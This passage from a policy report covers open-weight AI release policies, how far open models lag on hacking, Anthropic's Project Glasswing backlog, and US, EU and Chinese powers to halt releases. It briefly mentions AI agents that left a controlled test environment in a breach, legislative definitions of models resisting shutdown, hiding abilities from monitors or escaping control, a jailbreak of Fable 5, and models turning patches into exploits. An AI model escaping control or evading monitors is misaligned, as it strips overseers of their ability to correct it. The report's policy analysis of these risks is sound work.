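Z.AI's warnings are notable because they addressed the harm that would remain after publication. An organisation that fixes a flaw before releasing the weights is safe from that flaw, however many copies circulate. Developers have also started to use outside reviewers. Tencent worked with Fangcun and the Israeli-American company Alice on Hy4, and Z.AI worked with Concordia AI in September, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*.

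Safety may not be the only motive. In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, and the ban would be less likely to affect a company that had removed such abilities. In August, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing officially wants both openness and control but had not settled how to balance them.

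DeepSeek has the most detailed policy. It had previously described itself as releasing all its weights under a permissive licence, but in December 2026 it published conditions for doing so, which 程 (2026) sets out in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek assigns the model to one of three levels in each area the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

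| Level | How the model compares with others | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | None beyond the standard assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above those, but below the leading frontier models | Tests without guardrails, safeguards that preferably last after release, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading frontier models | A documented safety margin below a "red line" of unacceptable risk |

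At L2, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages. According to Inc. Russia, it assesses hosted services separately, so a model that fails the L3 condition could still be offered as one. The company thus demands more evidence before releasing the weights, which it can't undo.

The levels are relative, however, so the same abilities can become easier to publish over time. Once any company releases a stronger open model, DeepSeek can classify a slightly weaker model as L1 if it updates its comparison list. An L3 model can also fall to L2 when closed models improve, even though it is no less dangerous. The policy partly guards against this by requiring staff to record a release's marginal and cumulative contributions to each risk. It also calls for a comparison with the red lines at both L2 and L3.

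Only the red lines could set an absolute limit, and they are still vague. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning. The committee that applies them has at least seven members, all from the company's own teams. DeepSeek promises to publish a summary of its tests and its reasons with each release, but it documents the safety margin internally. Testing without guardrails is also less thorough than OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, which included retraining the model, as an attacker could.

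DeepSeek would risk losing customers if it held a model back. Those who must keep their data on their own machines could no longer use its best models, and Inc. Russia points out that they could turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others.

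## How soon do others reach the same capability?

Criminals can switch to another developer's model as easily as customers can, so withholding one dangerous model mainly delays their access to its abilities. Whether that delay makes anyone safer depends on how soon somebody else offers the same abilities and on what defenders do before then.

Other closed-model developers can follow within weeks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. OpenAI could still monitor GPT-5.5's users and cut off their access. Comparable open-weight models take some months longer to arrive, and releasing one permanently ends that control.

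### How far open models lag behind

Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model roughly equals and counting the months between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has done this for general ability and lists its older and newer estimates in *Open-weight models*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking.

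| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | The best available since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Hacking | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
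| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch AI combined many standard tests into a single score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025, 150) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5).

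The estimated lag for open models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these runs. Under this lenient standard, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher.

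The true lag may be even longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. However, some private testers run Chinese models through outside hosts, which may degrade their performance. Epoch AI also leaves out closed models with too few public results, including some of the most capable.

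AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 from June did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It also had them attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also had no defenders.

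The newest figure, from October, doesn't show that the gap in hacking has widened again, since Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

When the leading models are improving fast, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable. The US testing body CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin and could not complete the hardest stages of an attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

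Open models can also improve in jumps, so an average lag is a poor forecast. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model also became much better at exploiting them, which Z.AI had not intended, and more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of writing exploits. The company delayed publishing the weights because of the risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, by Z.AI's own figures, the model trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among those the company tested.

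### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Others catch up partly because developers keep finding better training methods, so reaching a given level of ability takes less computation each year. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished two consequences of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model that matches an older model's capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including those with the most computing power, gets a better model from the same amount of computation.

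The two effects work at the same time. A small company may reach last year's best performance while the largest developers, using the same discoveries on far more chips, move further ahead. Dangerous abilities should therefore usually appear first at a few large companies, where a government can look for them. But the large developers' lead doesn't protect anyone from the older abilities that smaller companies can now reach, which may already be dangerous.

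The speed of the access effect depends on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose a capability first needs 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the requirement falls tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, after 12 × log 10 / log r months.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
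| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The drop matters because many more developers can afford the smaller amount. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used just under 10²⁵ FLOP to train V4-Pro.

The slowest rate has the most evidence behind it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The margin of error was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 each year. The rate of 6 is an assumption that allows for faster recent progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, found gains higher than the earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

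The two fastest rates come from Aaron Scher's December 2025 post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*. Scher looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across these levels was 16× per year, and an average using his own weights was 60×. He warned that the quick analysis might contain major mistakes. For the following year, he forecast a rate of about 20×, with an 80% chance that the true rate would be between 2× and 200×.

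Recent models make such high rates at least conceivable. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's scale, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation as OpenAI. However, it labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and OpenAI may not have been trying to reach that score with as little computation as possible. Moonshot may also have had help that OpenAI lacked, since Anthropic accuses it of training on Claude's answers. Such training, called distillation, lets a follower use less computation without discovering a better method.

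Running a model also gets cheaper, which matters more to most attackers than the cost of training. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but on the short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 always solved, it cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of the best models from no more than a year earlier, so a determined attacker won't always need to rent a data centre.

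### The adaptation window

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that a government can't keep a capability scarce for long without increasingly intrusive controls, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. She proposed that governments use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability to prepare. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer"; this report calls it the adaptation window.

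The delay before others reach the same capability helps only if defenders know that it has begun and can do something useful before it ends. A developer can use a restricted release to give defenders the new capability before attackers have it, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

The partners were well placed to use it. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI*. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

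Finding flaws has proved easier than fixing them. Most of the ten thousand serious flaws that Anthropic announced in May were in the partners' own software, and Anthropic did not give the total number that the partners had fixed. Information is much better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which much of the internet relies on. A public dashboard by Anthropic (2026) shows how many flaws its models have found there, and a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026) preserved the figures from May.

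| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May column shows how little defenders had fixed when comparable models became available. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later. Both models had safeguards to keep ordinary users from using the most dangerous hacking abilities, but the June jailbreak showed that safeguards can fail.

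By November the share of reported flaws with a patch had risen from 6% to 12%, but the backlog had tripled. Maintainers had fixed about 100 flaws a month since May. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the reports they already had.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the 90 days had passed for the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, 967 of them would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

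Some of the 967 were probably never real flaws. By May, Anthropic had sent out 1,129 reports without checking them first, at the request of maintainers. Outside security firms later reviewed only 6,376 of almost 38,000 findings and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. In October, Anthropic released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic with this and other tools. Of these, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Checking false reports takes time that maintainers could have spent on real flaws.

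Critics think the project looks worse than Anthropic admits. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the May figures and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's list of individual flaws, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. Neither company has explained the difference. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of 442 publicly recorded flaws credited to Anthropic.

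That last figure may mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that the window was preventing attacks, since attackers did not yet have an unrestricted model as good as Mythos Preview, and that some attacks went unnoticed. The figure is weak evidence about the thousands of flaws that have no public record yet.

Large organisations with their own security staff did much better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they could change the code themselves, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

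If Mythos Preview's abilities spread with the lag AISI measured, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns that its measurements can't predict whether open models will repeat a jump of that size, and it is unclear whether any had done so by November. But open models could already attack recently repaired software. Firefox's developers publish corrected code before the update reaches users, so anyone can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and required only one click from the victim.

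A patch therefore protects only the users who install it, and releasing one can temporarily raise the risk for everyone else, because attackers can study it at once. A hospital with old equipment may wait months for the update. Anthropic's count of patches doesn't show how many users have installed them.

### Resilience or preventing spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should put most of their effort into withstanding misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limits on the spread of powerful models are hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widely available and training costs keep falling. They think such limits also make society more fragile, because everyone depends on the few companies allowed to hold the models, and a single leak can defeat the policy. They would rather strengthen defenses against attacks,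 for example by improving software security and the screening of dangerous biological materials. Kapoor's marginal-risk test for open models is consistent with this view.

They are optimistic about hacking in particular. Software makers can use the same tools as attackers and search their code before releasing it, so better tools for finding flaws have tended to help defence. Firefox is good evidence for this. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

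Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated and opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities. He argues that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The open-source backlog supports his argument, since defenders had not fixed most of the flaws they knew about, even with early access, free use of the model and months of warning.

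But the same figures also show that a government will gain little from restricting a model if it spends nothing on repairs. At about 100 patches a month, postponing an open release by three months would allow time for roughly 300 more. If paid engineers had doubled the pace of patching since May, maintainers would have fixed over 500 more flaws by November without any further delay. This comparison treats all flaws as equally serious, which they aren't, and it may be hard to hire enough people who understand the code.

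Biology is the harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor because, as Amodei warns, defences can take years to build. Regulators authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was exceptionally fast by historical standards, and distribution took much longer. Those 11 months alone exceed most of the lags measured so far, and work on a vaccine would begin only after an attack.

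An adaptation window could still help in biology if governments used it to build defences that work against many pathogens. They could stockpile protective masks, improve ventilation in public buildings and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. These measures would take years to put in place across many countries, and none would stop every attack.

No one knows how long the lag would be in biology. AISI says its hacking results can't be generalised to other abilities, and general test scores may be a poor guide to how much a model helps with laboratory work. The lag could be longer if dangerous biological knowledge is easier to leave out of training, or shorter if that knowledge is a by-product of general scientific skill.

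Restraint by the leading developer may be enough if defenders need only a few more months. If they need decades, or if no adequate defence exists, a government would have to restrain every developer able to reach the capability, and their number grows as costs fall. If training becomes 3 times as efficient each year, a capability that first needs 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²³ after a little over six years. At 60 times a year, it would take 20 months. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used more than 10²³ FLOP in 2023 to train Llama 2-13B, a fairly small model that it gave away. Efficiency gains may well slow before they cut the requirement a thousandfold, since a small model may be unable to store all the knowledge in a large one. If they don't slow, a government trying to stop the spread would eventually have to watch thousands of companies and universities.

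## Can governments stop a model from being released?

Holding a model back gains time only if a government can make the developer do it. No US federal law requires developers to get permission to release a model. Since June 2026 the US government has relied on a voluntary review, and on developers knowing what happened to Anthropic. Congress is considering stronger powers. The European Union can already force a model off its market, and China requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public.

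### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before his government forced Fable 5 offline. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to set a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify.

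The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

The order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can refuse the review, or release the model regardless of what the NSA finds, without breaching the order.

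According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and the cut was a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The review comes before restricted release, so the government can see a model before any outside partner does. But if the order had applied to Mythos Preview, the defenders who used it as partners to find flaws might have received it up to a month later.

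The review may also come late in a company's internal use of a model. In August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials can learn more about what the public will get by testing a near-final version, but by then staff may have been using the model for weeks, which is METR's objection to testing before release.

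The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which could help with the backlog of unrepaired software. However, the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The unpublished framework

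The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete but has not published it. Axios reported in September that officials presented the final version to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies were mostly working from memory. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it allowed companies to share models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

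Outsiders know about the framework only through unnamed sources, who told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. While the government has a model, the framework limits employees' access to it and calls for secure storage and detailed logs. These precautions matter because the review creates another place from which someone could steal the model.

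The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them once they are released. It therefore gives the government an early look at models that their developers could still withdraw after release, but not at open models, which nobody can withdraw.

Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score below the threshold. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision "baffling", Fortune (2026) reported. According to Semafor, companies that officials did not brief may stay out of the review because they know too little about it.

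### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

The government influenced a release before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said it would initially limit access to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements and argues that the system is voluntary "in name only".

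The centre is close to the Democratic Party, but conservatives and libertarians have made the same charge. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the June order as compulsory approval in practice and cites both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

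In a licensing system, the government must be able to withhold permission and penalize companies that go ahead without it. In June it seemed able to do both, at least from OpenAI's perspective. The government had just shut down a product from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, even though compliance was described as voluntary in the order. But OpenAI may not have needed much of a threat to accept a voluntary review. It had let the government test models since 2024 and, on the day Trump signed the order, called for mandatory testing before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

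The delay also lasted only 12 days. That is long enough to fix a known fault or warn a few organisations, but far too short for maintainers to fix thousands of software flaws.

A developer could challenge a formal licensing requirement in court. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing that had no basis in a statute. When a developer instead agrees to a government request, no judge examines the request, the public doesn't learn what the government found, and rivals can't tell whether officials would treat them the same way. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to provide that power openly, with disclosure and access to the courts.

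### Three bills and a company's draft

Members of Congress have introduced three bills that would give the government a formal role. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) and the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) both date from 23 July 2026.

| | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
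|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSA, under rules from the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Mainly the developer, with checks by auditors and licensed private verifiers |
| On what finding | The model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | A serious incident has already occurred outside testing | The model's expected benefits do not outweigh its catastrophic risk |
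| How fast | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The company must obey as soon as practicable | Developers' safety plans fall due a year after the act passes |
| Unreleased models | Reviewed before first release, with no limit on internal use | Apparently not covered | Covered, including internal use |

Only the American AI Security Act would normally hold a model back until officials had finished reviewing it. The developer would have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, or before re-releasing it after a substantial change. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but an overloaded agency would let dangerous models through by default.

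Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company would have to obey a shutdown order even while asking the Secretary to reconsider it. The company could make that request within 48 hours, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court.

A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company earning $500 million a year, the bill's minimum, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one earning $50 billion. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which might worry the larger company more than the fine.

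But the Secretary could use the shutdown power only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. In such an incident, a model resists a shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitors, escapes control, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The jailbreak of Fable 5 was none of these, so the act would not have authorised the June order.

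The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested at the time. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill's definition of one kind of structured testing requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill also applies only to a company that offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes a research model that nobody outside the company can use, and a new model in its first year on sale. The Department of Homeland Security could, and probably would have to, widen the definitions by regulation.

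The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three that clearly covers internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A large developer would have to publish a plan explaining how it decides whether to release such a model or use it internally. It would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. Private verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers as well. Publishing a model's weights would count as a substantial modification, which calls for a new review of the risks.

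The bill defines a "large" developer as one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A well-funded company that sold nothing and kept its models for its own research could fall outside that definition. Apollo Research's scenario of a company secretly automating its research involves this kind of unsold model, although an established company would have revenue from other products. The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, models with the same abilities would require less computing than the threshold, and the law would no longer cover them.

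The bill partly avoids the problem of small risks that add up. Dangerous information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can already find it somewhere "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse a release by saying that a rival's model already provides the same information. But another clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a downloadable model makes it public.

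Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to intervene earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If a developer plans to publish a model's weights on Monday, officials who can act only once the danger is imminent may have just a weekend to stop the release.

Anthropic has drafted its own proposal, with a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk with almost the same figures, but Anthropic would leave the decision to a federal judge. The company's preference is understandable after June, because an administration would find it harder to turn a judge against a company it disliked, and the judge would have to hear the company's evidence as well as the government's. But a judge knows less about AI than the NSA and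 might have to rule on classified tests within hours.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

None of the three bills is known to have reached a vote of the full House by early December. The American AI Security Act was with the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was instead rewriting the bill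 and might go ahead without him. The original would have replaced many state laws, but her version would override only weaker ones. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

From January, Democrats will be able to choose which bills come to a vote, but they can't override a presidential veto on their own. An override takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes.

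The president has so far preferred promises from the companies. On 29 September he and six of them signed a one-page accord that commits the companies to internal controls, safety teams, outside auditors and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January, the White House said in a statement carried by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should cover training as well as use, so they apply earlier in a model's development than the June order does, but they are voluntary, and a company that breaks its promise can still release its model.

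### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It does not require approval before release, but Article 55 makes providers of the most powerful models test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The European Commission can also add other models.

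If the European Commission has serious concerns, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets it run its own evaluation of a model, and Article 93 lets it ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
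| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

The Commission had no power to fine OpenAI or Anthropic during the events of June and July 2026 because its enforcement powers did not begin until August.

These powers mostly apply only once a model is on the market. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale or into service. The internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face breach would probably have fallen outside the Act, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

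There are two partial exceptions. First, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the computing threshold. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission can learn of a model before its training is finished. Second, the Act's preamble treats a model as outside the market only if its internal use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. If a company uses a secret model to write the code for a product it sells in Europe, a regulator could argue that the model is essential to the product. The company would have a strong reply, because it could probably have written the code another way.

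In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

A recall under the Act would remove a hosted model from Europe only, and it could not reach weights that people had already downloaded.

### China

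China controls release mainly through a filing requirement that works much like a licence. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This includes chatbots for the general public.

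The assessments mainly test what a chatbot says. A technical standard from 2024 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Most of the risks on the standard's list concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and individual rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into foreign computers.

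China's measures on generative AI exempt companies and research institutes that don't offer it to the public in China, so they don't cover internal use. Because the measures regulate services, it isn't clear that they apply to a company that only posts weights for others to download. But most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot and have to file for that.

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could be used to attack critical infrastructure. The ban could have a much larger effect, because Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models. If it took effect and covered published weights, it would be the first rule by a major government to stop some open-weight releases because of what the models can do. Developers could keep publishing if it covered only sales and private transfers.

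A Chinese export ban would protect people abroad more than people in China, unless it also stopped publication at home. Beijing may still want a ban, because attackers abroad could use the models against Chinese hospitals and power grids. Beijing could also use export rules to keep valuable technology from competitors, so the ban might also cover models that aren't dangerous.

### Developers a government can't reach

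Each of these systems depends on a known company with something to lose in the country concerned. The American framework offers companies the government's goodwill, but *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying "China doesn't care about that". Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3.

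The administration has considered other tools. One draft order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also weighed putting developers on the Entity List, which stops foreign companies from getting American technology without a licence. In Congress, Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. These measures affect who uses a model in the United States after its release, but none would stop Moonshot from publishing another.

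Reviewing only American closed models could even help Chinese developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that the framework might boost Chinese open-source companies. An American developer is unlikely to lose many customers because of a 30-day review alone, but it could if the review were long or unpredictable.

Someone who publishes weights anonymously is even harder to deter, because a government can't fine a person it can't identify. After LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies kept circulating through file-sharing networks that have no central server to shut down.

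Anonymous release of the largest models is mostly a problem of theft. Nobody can yet train one in secret from home, so an anonymous publisher would have to be a thief or an insider, and a law restricting release adds little to the laws against stealing. Better security at the developer would help more. As training gets cheaper, small groups will be able to build today's dangerous models themselves, and some will release them anonymously.

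US export law is also poorly suited to stopping publication. It generally exempts software and technology that anyone can obtain, so a company that gives its model to the whole world may face fewer restrictions than one that sells it to a single foreign customer. A Biden administration rule added export controls on the weights of advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review.

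### Is publishing weights protected speech?

In the United States, a developer could argue that a ban on publishing weights violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The argument comes from a dispute about encryption in the 1990s. The government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, and it counted posting the software online as export. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written.

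A federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion to silence them. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. The withdrawn ruling is influential but doesn't bind other courts.

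Weights are also computer files, and researchers publish them so that others can study and build on their work. If courts treat weights like Bernstein's program, a rule that forbids publishing them without approval is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it takes place. American courts allow prior restraints only in exceptional cases.

The most direct argument against treating weights as protected speech is that nobody reads them. The Bernstein panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code, and it left open whether the same protection applied to code that only a machine can follow. A person would learn almost nothing from looking through a model's trillion numbers. But this doesn't settle the question, because music on a disc is protected even though nobody can read the disc's data.

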